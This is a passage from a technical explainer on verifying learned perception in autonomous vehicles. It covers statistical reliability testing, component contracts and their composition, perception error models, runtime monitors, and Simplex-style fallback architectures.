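If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, and the car needs 476 million miles. The method requires a quarter of the classical distance when prior evidence is strong, but more than the classical distance when it is weak. Strong prior evidence also reduces testing for looser thresholds. An assessor who is 90% confident that a component fails less than once in 10,000 cases needs about 830 tests without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of the classical 2,995.

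Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the manufacturer's original goal, because the assessor has no grounds for believing in anything better. Failures also greatly increase the mileage required. In one comparison with 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles, while the classical method required 5 billion.

The conclusion depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior beliefs who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. High confidence after a short test therefore requires high confidence beforehand. Engineers cannot prove the design of the learned parts correct, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

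The other reply is to build that idea into the architecture. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

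Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple system contains any fault. If the simple system has no fault, it never fails. If it has one, the worst case is that it fails whenever the complex system does, so the probability that both fail together is at most p × q. Multiplying is valid here because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, regardless of how hard that demand is. With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000, and supporting it does not require 300,000 tests. Assessors must still estimate both numbers, and Littlewood and Rushby show that doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other.

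In a braking system, the learned detector could only be the complex part. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think a neural network for a real application is unlikely ever to be free of faults, because it has no full specification and its failures are too easy to find. They propose pairing the network with a monitor that rejects inputs on which the network may be wrong, and stating the result as a bound on the error with a confidence level. They left for future work how to combine the monitor's error with the share of inputs it can judge.

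Littlewood and Rushby note that letting either of two channels trigger a safety action makes a failure to act less likely but may make needless action more likely. A car with a second, simple trigger for the brakes would brake needlessly more often. A needless shutdown at a power station leaves the reactor in a safe state, but needless braking on a motorway is itself a hazard, so the simple channel needs its own limit on false alarms.

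Computers have become much faster since 1993, and testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate, agrees that this moves the limits, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others often cite one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

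### What an average hides

Even a long test can mislead if the acceptance criterion concerns only an overall rate. To avoid this, *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, night". The contract's assumptions describe how likely the car is to be in each situation, and its guarantees describe how well the component performs in each one.

Each guarantee takes the form of an *opinion*, which divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a detector with r detections and s misses in a situation, they are:

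- Belief: r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- Disbelief: s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty: 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The researchers trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images. The images taken in fog at dawn or dusk contained 22 people, of whom it detected 5 and missed 17. Belief is therefore 5 ÷ 24 = 0.208, disbelief is 17 ÷ 24 = 0.708, and uncertainty is 2 ÷ 24 = 0.083. The expected value of *recall*, the share of people that the detector finds, is the belief plus half the uncertainty, because without evidence the method treats a detection and a miss as equally likely. Here it is 0.208 + 0.042 = 0.25.

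| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector's performance in fog could hardly affect whether it met a criterion for pooled recall. Missing all 22 people would have lowered pooled recall by only 0.02 percentage points. More testing with the same mix of weather would have made the pooled figure more precise, but no more sensitive to performance in fog.

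The researchers also combined the separate opinions into an overall one, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, its expected recall was the same as in the pooled opinion, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large. For the other kinds of object they report, the factor ranged from 15 for bicycles to 25 for cars. The difference arises because pooling ignores how little evidence there is for some situations and how uncertain their frequencies are. But even the larger uncertainty for people is only 0.0017, too small to cause concern. The problem shows up in the separate opinions, so an acceptance criterion has to set limits for them too.

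Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of cases and is not a confidence level. The researchers list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall looks adequate but more tests are needed. However, the detector found only 5 of 22 independent cases, and the Clopper-Pearson bound puts recall below 42% at 95% confidence. The detector is therefore clearly worse in fog than on a clear day, although exactly how much worse is unknown. For trucks on foggy nights, there was a single case, which the detector missed. The opinion gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, and the detector should be treated as untested in those conditions.

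The method relies on knowing which situation each case belongs to. If the weather is uncertain, it divides the evidence, so a miss might count as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers moved part of the clear-day evidence into two harder situations, snowy nights and fog at dawn. Snowy nights already had plenty of data, so their figures changed only moderately. Fog at dawn had so little data that even a small amount of misplaced evidence visibly changed the results. By the formulas above, moving 1% of the clear-day cases into fog at dawn would raise its expected recall from 0.25 to about 0.51 and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong figure would look better supported than the right one.

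The method treats the outcomes within a situation as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not matter and no case is known in advance to be harder than another. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. Missing a pedestrian close to the car is worse than missing someone far away and half hidden, and misses may cluster among people in dark clothes at night. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker was a cluster of this kind, and dividing the cases by weather and light would not have revealed it. Several of the 22 people in the fog may also have been in the same image, in which case there were fewer than 22 independent tests.

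Dividing the situations more finely reduces these problems but quickly increases the number of tests. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations. At 2,995 tests per situation, that is about 177 million tests, many of them in combinations that hardly ever occur. A practical criterion can include only the few divisions that engineers expect to matter, with looser thresholds or lower confidence where exposure is rare. Engineers can also remove a situation from the operational design domain, which is one of the responses *CUBICS* suggests for the fog.

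### Using a test set more than once

All these calculations assume that the test cases did not influence the component. But labelled driving data is expensive, and when a component fails a test, its developers want to correct it and test it again on the same data.

Suppose developers test a series of versions that are all exactly at the threshold, so that each has a 5% chance of passing, and that the versions' failures are independent. The chance that at least one of m versions passes is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 40% for 10 versions and 64% for 20. A version that passes does so by luck, because it is no better than those that failed.

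If the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", it is enough to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide α by it. For 20 attempts, α falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which only doubles the number of failure-free tests required, from 2,995 to 5,989. This correction works because developers who learn only that a version failed cannot adapt the next one to particular test cases.

The test stops working when the developers learn more about the results. If the tester hands over the failed images, the developers can add them to the training data, and the next version may recognise those images without having improved on any others. At the extreme, a network could memorise all 2,995 cases and pass without a failure, yet still miss pedestrians in all other images. Detailed scores have a similar but weaker effect, because developers keep changes that happen to suit the test set, much as SMIRK's cut-off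 suited the development data better than new data.

Failed cases are also the most useful information a test produces, so withholding them would slow improvement. The usual compromise is to keep two data sets. Developers can use one as often as they like, while an independent tester keeps the other for acceptance only and replaces any cases whose details the developers have seen. Even then, the result applies only to the version tested, and two networks that both pass can behave differently on the road. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the supplier cannot simply count the old component's successes toward the corrected one. The contract therefore has to specify how many attempts the supplier has, what the tester will disclose after a failure, and who pays for new test cases.

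## From component guarantees to a claim about the whole system

An acceptance test might show, with 95% confidence, that a camera component meets its contract in at least 99% of runs. The theorem behind independent development does not cover such a component, so engineers must work out how often all the contracts hold at once, which depends on whether the components tend to fail in the same runs.

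### Probabilities inside and outside a contract

Researchers attach probabilities to contracts in two ways. In the first, the assumption and the guarantee remain ordinary statements, and the probability measures how often the component keeps the contract. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), which takes this approach, a component satisfies a contract "with level α". Refinement also has a level, and if a component satisfies one contract with level α, engineers can compute the level with which it satisfies a second contract that the first refines.

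In the second approach, the probability is part of the guarantee. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) uses *chance constraints*, which require a quantity to stay within a limit with at least a given probability. In one example, a building's room temperature must be comfortable with more than 80% confidence at any time of day. A component either meets such a requirement or does not, so the ordinary rules of refinement and composition apply. SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians is a requirement of this kind. However, composing such contracts gives only a separate rate for each component, and calculating a rate for the car from these requires the same arithmetic as the first approach.

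### Adding up the failures

Suppose the camera component keeps its contract in 99% of runs and the brakes keep theirs in 98%. The camera component fails in 1% of runs and the brakes in 2%, so at least one of them fails in at most 3%. Both contracts therefore hold in at least 97% of runs. This is the *union bound*. For n components with failure probabilities q₁ to qₙ, it is:

P(all contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

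If ten components each meet their contracts in 99% of runs, all ten meet them together in at least 90% of runs. With a hundred such components, this guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

The bound is valid however the failures are related. It is exact if the two components never fail in the same run. If the brakes fail whenever the camera component fails, both contracts hold in 98% of runs. The true figure therefore lies between 97% and 98%.

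All the probabilities must refer to the same unit, such as a run. A camera component may be wrong in only 1 image out of 1,000, but a 30-second run at 10 images per second contains 300 images. The union bound then guarantees only a 70% probability that the component is right on all of them.

The union bound also means that testing components separately takes many more tests than testing the whole system. If a car with ten components must be safe in 99.9% of runs, each component can fail on average in only 1 run in 10,000. The chances of wrongly accepting a component also add up, so 95% confidence in the whole car requires 99.5% confidence in each component. Each component would then have to pass about 53,000 tests without a failure, whereas 2,995 failure-free tests of the whole car would support the same claim. Testing every component separately is therefore worthwhile only if component tests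 are much cheaper, engineers will reuse the results, or proofs can replace some of the tests.

### Failures with a common cause

If two components fail independently, engineers can multiply their probabilities of working. For the camera component and the brakes, this gives 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02%, compared with 97% from the union bound, so assuming independence gains little when every component has to work.

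It matters far more when one component can serve as a backup for another. Suppose a camera and a laser sensor each fail in 0.2% of encounters in clear air and in 50% of those in fog. Fog is present in 2% of encounters, and the two sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

| | Clear air | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sensor fails | 0.2% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Both sensors fail | 0.0004% | 25% | 0.5% |

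Multiplying the sensors' overall failure rates (1.2% × 1.2%) gives about 1 joint failure in 7,000 encounters. The true rate is 1 in 200, about 35 times as high, because most failures of either sensor happen in fog, when the other is likely to fail too. Without more information, engineers can safely claim only that the sensors fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails.

Like weather, a software fault or calibration error can be a common cause of failure. Software that combines several sensors often relies on their faults being independent, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera, because the radar still measures distance. The assumption can fail when a software fault freezes or delays data before the sensors' outputs are combined, or when a calibration error shifts the position of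 everything a sensor detects while the sensor still appears healthy.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) objects to the usual practice of feeding camera, radar and laser data into a single perception channel. Although the sensors' fields of view overlap, the channel works well only while every sensor does, and mud on the camera lens or large metal plates on the road can disturb it. The paper favours separate channels, for example one for camera data and another for radar and laser data, each able to support safe driving by itself.

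Separate channels make independence more plausible, but engineers still have to measure it. In their experiments on correlated errors, Gottschalk and colleagues included networks that viewed the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, a rough stand-in for different sensors. They caution that their results do not carry over directly to cameras, lasers and radar, which differ much more. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by its size. In the fog example, a second laser would add little, but a radar could help a great deal.

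### Contracts that seldom apply

Because runs in which the assumption is false count as successes, a contract's success rate can be very misleading. Suppose the assumption holds in 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of those. The component breaks its contract in 5% of all runs, so "A implies G" holds in 95% of them. Yet the component is no better than a coin toss whenever the contract applies. In general:

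P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) × P(G fails when A holds)

The table shows how little a contract that holds in 95% of all runs may guarantee.

| Share of runs in which the assumption holds | Lowest possible success rate in those runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

A supplier could raise the success rate by narrowing the assumption, without improving the component. To prevent this, an acceptance criterion can count only runs in which the assumption holds, or require the supplier to report how often the assumption holds.

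### Three kinds of evidence

*ScenicProver*, which Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025, calculates a probability for a whole system from evidence about its parts. It builds on Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, such as a road with varying weather and traffic. The tool defines a contract's probability as the share of runs in which "A implies G" holds, so the warning about rare assumptions applies here too. Its test reports help by counting the runs in which an assumption failed.

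Engineers can support a contract in three ways:

- Tests: the tool draws random scenes, simulates them, counts how often the contract holds and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound.
- Proofs: if Lean accepts a proof that the contract always holds, its probability is 1, however common each kind of scene is.
- Supplier assurances: the engineer enters a probability and a confidence level, and the tool takes both as given.

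When the tool composes contracts, it adds their failure probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% together. Multiplying is valid only if the evidence is independent, but the union bound, which does not require independence, also gives 99.8%, so the assumption makes little difference here. An error in the simulator is a bigger concern because it could distort every test, and the confidence levels do not account for such errors.

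The tool's main innovation is the *weak merge*, which combines two contracts for the same component. The merged contract applies when either assumption holds, and it guarantees that at least one of the two original guarantees holds. It is most useful when both contracts have the same guarantee under different conditions. In the braking study, one contract guarantees an accurate distance when the radar and laser are within their suppliers' conditions, and the other guarantees it in all other scenes, so the merged contract covers every scene.

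The engineers prove the first contract from the suppliers' assurances and the properties of the median. The tool then draws scenes at random and checks the weather and the width of the car in front to see whether the proof covers each scene. It counts the covered scenes as successes and simulates the rest. This saves time only if the tool can tell from the starting scene whether the proof applies. If it could start to snow halfway through a run, for example, the starting weather would not be enough to tell.

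### Emergency braking and a drone

Vin and colleagues compared this method with testing alone in two simulated studies, each with 8 hours of testing. The table gives the lower bounds on the probability that the system satisfies its contract.

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by a proof | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound with the proof | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound from whole-system testing | 91.55% | 99.61% |
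| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone has to fly along a wall and stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind. In whole-system testing, the drone passed all 1,752 simulated runs, and none of them broke the contract's assumption. With the proof, the researchers simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes without simulating them. Under the formula for tests without a failure, the lower bound on the success rate is 99.61% for 1,752 successes and 99.81% for 3,718. Reaching the higher bound by testing alone would have taken roughly another 8 hours.

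In the braking study, 15 minutes of testing with the proof gave a better bound than 8 hours without it. The perception contract requires the distance estimate to stay within 0.1 m of the true distance throughout the run. With the proof, the tool's lower bound on the probability of this was 95.59%. The researchers assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, and subtracting the other 1% lowers the bound to 94.59%. The 8-hour comparison was labelled whole-system testing, but it tested only perception and also relied on the brake assumption and a proof for the controller. Its lower bound was 92.55%, or 91.55% after the same subtraction. The study therefore measures the benefit of splitting up the perception contract, not of dividing the car into components.

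The published counts for braking do not agree well. In the direct test of perception, 220 of the 3,594 runs that counted broke the contract, a success rate of 93.88%. If the true rate were at least 95.59%, as the analysis with the proof implies, one would expect no more than about 160 failures. The simplest explanation is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof assumes, although a difference between the two test series could also explain the gap. If the sensors did break those guarantees, the proof would still be valid, but one of its premises would be false.

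Vin and colleagues gave no evidence for those guarantees. They assumed that the sensors meet their suppliers' specifications, which they justified by supposing regulatory oversight, and they also assumed the figure for the brakes. Their simulation modelled the camera by adding a small amount of random noise to the true distance, whatever the weather, instead of using a trained network. In real snow, the camera and the laser could fail together, and the median of the three sensors could then be badly wrong. They left the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

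The braking result is also limited to slow traffic, because the car's contract assumes that both cars travel at no more than 5.4 m/s, about 19 km/h. Even at these speeds, a bound of 94.59% allows failure in about 1 run in 18. The true crash rate could be much lower, because the calculation treats every run with a distance error above 0.1 m as a possible crash.

### Modelling the effect of perception errors

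The other route avoids this pessimism by calculating what happens after each error. Suppose a car can stop for a pedestrian if it detects them at 60 m, 45 m or 30 m, and its detector misses 40% of pedestrians at 60 m, 20% at 45 m and 5% at 30 m. If the misses are independent, the car hits 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.4% of pedestrians. A contract requiring detection at all three distances would be far less informative, because the union bound guarantees only that it holds in at least 35% of encounters.

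For a real controller, researchers build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. They record how often the network gives each output in each true state. The controller's program and the physics of the vehicle determine which state each output leads to, and software called a model checker computes the probability of an accident. The researchers do not have to analyse the network itself.

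These frequencies must match the conditions. Watson and colleagues compared their separate bright and dark models of the taxiing aircraft with one built from the pooled data. They calculated the probability that the plane leaves its permitted range of positions and headings during two stretches of 20 time steps. The plane starts with at least a 90% chance of being near the centre line and pointing roughly straight ahead.

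| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of leaving the permitted range |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled model overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. A second study simulated a model racing car and found that the worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% for a loop of four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. The researchers suggest that a designer might accept the car for clockwise tracks only.

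Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the order of conditions is not known in advance. They look for a requirement on the vehicle's starting position that still holds after any stretch it completes without an accident. If each stretch that starts this way has an accident probability of at most ε, then the probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The bound holds even if the stretches are not independent, because ε applies to every permitted starting position. For the aircraft in bright light, ε is 1%, so the accident probability over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 52% after two stretches. The researchers warn that the bound is not tight and that their models are highly simplified.

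They also treat measured frequencies as exact probabilities. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each frequency with an interval. They studied a braking system with YOLO11, another version of the YOLO detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for instance 5 m wide.
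2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. For 95% confidence in 20 bins at once, the union bound requires 99.75% confidence in each.
3. Widen each interval, because the detector may work better at one end of a bin than at the other. The researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data and add the amount by which it changes within the bin.
4. Have the model checker find the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that any values within the intervals allow.

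The researchers collected about 181,000 detection results from 500 drives at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, with the vehicle starting at 20 m/s, 50 m from a parked car, and it crashed in 330 runs. This is a poor braking system, but the purpose was to test the prediction. The method's predicted range contained the measured safety rate at every bin width they tried. Without its third step, the method succeeded only with narrow bins. An earlier method that used the frequencies without intervals failed at every width.

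The final range can be too wide to be useful if the bins are wide, because it must then be widened more, or if they are narrow, because each bin then contains less data. The proof also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their studies, but they did not prove it in general.

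An error model can also become invalid when the vehicle moves to a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar model, with intervals for the error rates, and then estimates how likely it is to fit data from the new environment. For each small region of states, the method starts by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, updates this belief with the new data, and calculates the probability that the true rates lie within the model's intervals. The paper can then claim, with a certain confidence, that the model still applies, and that if it does, the system is safe with at least a certain probability.

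In their first study, a simulated vehicle steers towards a target whose position it can measure only roughly. Confidence that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment, and 0.0000 in ten altered environments. However, the altered environments were easy to recognise, because the vehicle reached its target in at most about half its runs there. The researchers left out smaller changes that they could not clearly classify. They also report the median confidence over all regions, since regions with little data would otherwise dominate the result. A median can be high even if the model fits badly in a few regions, and those may be the dangerous ones. Wider intervals make the model more likely to fit, but they also lower the probability of safety that it can guarantee.

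Peper and colleagues also applied the method to a standard control problem in which a small car must climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from noisy images. The model has only two variables, position and speed, but it needed about 23,000 transitions. They consider scale the most obvious limitation of their method.

All three error models treat each perception error as a new random event, with a probability that depends only on the vehicle's state and the conditions. Real errors can persist from one image to the next, as they may have done for SMIRK's construction worker. In the example of the three distances, suppose the detector misses some people at every distance because of their clothing. If these include everyone it misses at 30 m, the car hits 5% of pedestrians instead of 0.4%. Modellers could make clothing one of the conditions, but only if they suspect that it matters,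 and every added condition requires more data. The tests by Cleaveland and colleagues used the same red Toyota Prius as the obstacle in every run, so they could not reveal such differences between obstacles.

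## Monitoring and enforcing a contract in operation

The probabilities in the last section come from tests that engineers run before a vehicle enters service. On the road, snow can start to fall, a lens can crack, and the mix of traffic can become different from that in the test data. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether an assumption or guarantee still holds. A system can also *enforce* a contract by blocking or replacing any command that would break it.

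### What a monitor can check

Some terms of a contract are as easy to check as a result's timestamp. For instance, a monitor can check that a confidence score is between 0 and 1 or that the car is travelling at no more than 70 km/h.

Some faults can be detected only by comparing several outputs. A component that estimates the distance to an obstacle could output "40 metres" for every image and still pass a range check. But if a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the distance should fall by 1.5 m between images taken 0.1 s apart. A monitor that checks the change in estimated distance against the car's speed would catch this fault almost at once.

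Other terms of the contract need evidence that a single result does not contain.

| Term of the contract | Evidence needed | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a result, ranges, top speed | The result and the car's own instruments | At once |
| Weather and light | Extra sensors, or another learned component | Within seconds, with some errors |
| Mix of situations | Counts over many journeys | After days or weeks |
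| Calibration of the scores | Many detections whose true outcome is known | Once someone has established the outcomes |
| Miss rate | Recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian | After a review |
| Meaning of "pedestrian" | Human judgement on unclear cases | After a review |

Calibration, for example, is slow to check because it requires many detections with known outcomes. If the contract requires 75% to 85% of detections scored near 0.8 to be correct, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 250 independent detections. The miss rate is harder to measure because a missed pedestrian leaves no output to examine.

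### From a violation to a response

A monitor is useful only if the system has a prepared response, called a *fallback*. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor triggers the fallback and records what happened, as in the seam contracts described earlier. Engineers can later use these records as evidence for the contract terms that no monitor could check at the time.

The right fallback depends on what failed. If one result arrives late, the controller can briefly use the previous one and allow for its age. If fog violates the contract's assumption about visibility, the next image will not help, and the car has to slow down or hand over to the driver. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work. If a car needs 23 m to stop, a warning 10 m before an obstacle is too late.

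False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a car's monitor wrongly reports a violation in one of every 10,000 images. At 10 images per second, or 36,000 an hour, that is 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered hard braking, the car would brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. If a real violation occurred once in 100 hours, there would be 360 false alarms for every real one, and drivers would soon ignore a warning light.

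Engineers can require two alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one in 2,800 hours. But successive images look alike, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause another in the next. Each extra image also delays the response by 0.1 s, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. A milder fallback, such as releasing the accelerator, makes false alarms less disruptive but gives less protection when the alarm is real.

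### When the true state is unknown

A monitor cannot check a perception contract directly on the road, because the set M(x) of permitted estimates depends on the true state x, and the car has only an estimate of x. The taxiing monitor described earlier avoided this problem because its simple model allowed it to compute the plane's position from past estimates.

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. The *preimage* of an estimate y is the set of all true states for which the contract permits y:

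M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state must be within the permitted error of the network's estimate. For example, if the contract permits distance errors of up to 2 m, an estimate of 25 m means that the obstacle is between 23 and 27 m away. A car that needs 23.25 m to react and stop must brake now, although it would have 1.75 m to spare if the estimate were exact.

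Their method gives the controller, instead of the network's estimate, the riskiest state in the preimage from which the car can still be kept safe. They proved that the car stays safe if the network conforms, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and the measure of risk ranks states so that any command that keeps the car safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one.

This condition is natural for distances, because braking that is hard enough for a near obstacle is also hard enough for a far one. It is harder to meet for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite commands. The researchers measured risk by how close the car was to an unsafe state, and chose the weights by trial.

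They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of possible answers rather than one, on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, instead of calculating the preimage from an existing contract.

The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers in 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the learned perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and it left its lane or hit the car in front in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. On average, the car took 2.8% longer to finish these 33 scenarios than with perfect perception, so the correction did not achieve safety by making the car crawl or stop.

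In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was at times outside the learned preimage, so the proof did not apply. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, although all three controllers used the same learned preimage. The choice of controller also seems to affect how much harm a lapse in conformance does. On data not used for training, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. A car on the road cannot detect the other 8.8% of cases, for the same reason that it could not check the original contract.

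### Monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Since a car cannot check its estimates against the truth, many monitors look for conditions in which the estimates are likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three such monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

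- A monitor for the operational design domain compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits. For instance, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles and must not roll more than 10 degrees.
- A monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in the training data.
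- A monitor for the network itself records which internal values occur when the network is right, and rejects a detection whose values lie outside those ranges.

On 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 new runways, the network was wrong in 20.2% of cases, with a badly placed box counted as an error. The figures below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate in accepted images |
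|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught about half of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better than chance, and the third did about twice as well. Together, the monitors also rejected 31.1% of the images even though the network had been right about them. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are still too high for safety-critical use.

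These figures somewhat understate the domain monitor's value. It is meant to reject images that the contract does not cover, even if the network gets them right. It also consists of simple rules that engineers can verify. But those rules covered only part of the written domain definition, which also required clear daylight and no fog or rain. The monitor could not check these conditions because the data set contained no weather information.

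The monitor for unfamiliar inputs did better, though not reliably, on images that the researchers had deliberately damaged. With slight random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor missed about 84% of those errors.

A network can also fail on ordinary images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a YOLOv8 detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They added monitors that reject suspicious images, each set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. When the monitor used any of three established methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images, almost no improvement.

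The researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. With this monitor, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. The advantage shrank when the images differed from the training data. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of altered images, including cartoons and sketches, it rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%.

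Even at its best, this monitor let through images in which the detector missed 15.5% of the people. Its false alarm rate is also far too high for a car, since rejecting 5% of good images at 10 images per second would mean up to 1,800 false alarms an hour. The monitor also needs a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured how much time this adds.

### A simple component that can overrule the learned one

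Monitors for learned components miss many errors, so engineers often prefer a design in which safety does not depend on detecting them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual one, the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on running systems. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple controller can keep it safe, and a monitor switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that the simple controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. In a car, for example, a controller that can only stop the vehicle may be enough.

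The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover if it took over now, not whether the learned controller is right. In the braking example, the simple controller needs 23.25 m to stop from 15 m/s, so the monitor must switch to it before the gap falls below that distance. The engineers then have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes, but not the network.

For more complicated vehicles, the states from which recovery is possible are hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. Formulas that engineers work out in advance take almost no time to check, but they may trigger the switch much earlier than necessary. The alternative is to calculate the safe states during operation, which takes computing time on the vehicle.

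The original design also assumes that the monitor knows the true state. If a learned camera component misses an obstacle, a verified controller that relies on the same component will drive into it. *Perception Simplex* (2022) therefore adds a second, simple way to detect obstacles. A laser scanner measures distances along a vertical row of beams, and a short program compares the slopes between neighbouring points. Flat ground gives a slope near zero, so a sharp change in slope means something is standing on the road.

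The program detects obstacles but does not identify them, because a car can avoid a collision without that information. This keeps the program simple enough for a mathematical proof that, at each distance, it detects every obstacle above a certain height. Engineers can use this result and the braking distance to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

The proof has its own assumptions. The laser light must return from the first solid object it meets, which may not happen if the surface is very reflective, transparent or light-absorbing. At 75 m, the obstacle must be at least about 17 cm wide. Haze reduces the scanner's range to roughly a tenth, and dense fog to a hundredth. If the range fell from 75 m to 7.5 m, a car with the braking figures used earlier would have to stay below about 28 km/h. The system therefore still needs a visibility monitor, but this monitor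 checks a much simpler assumption than "the image resembles the training data".

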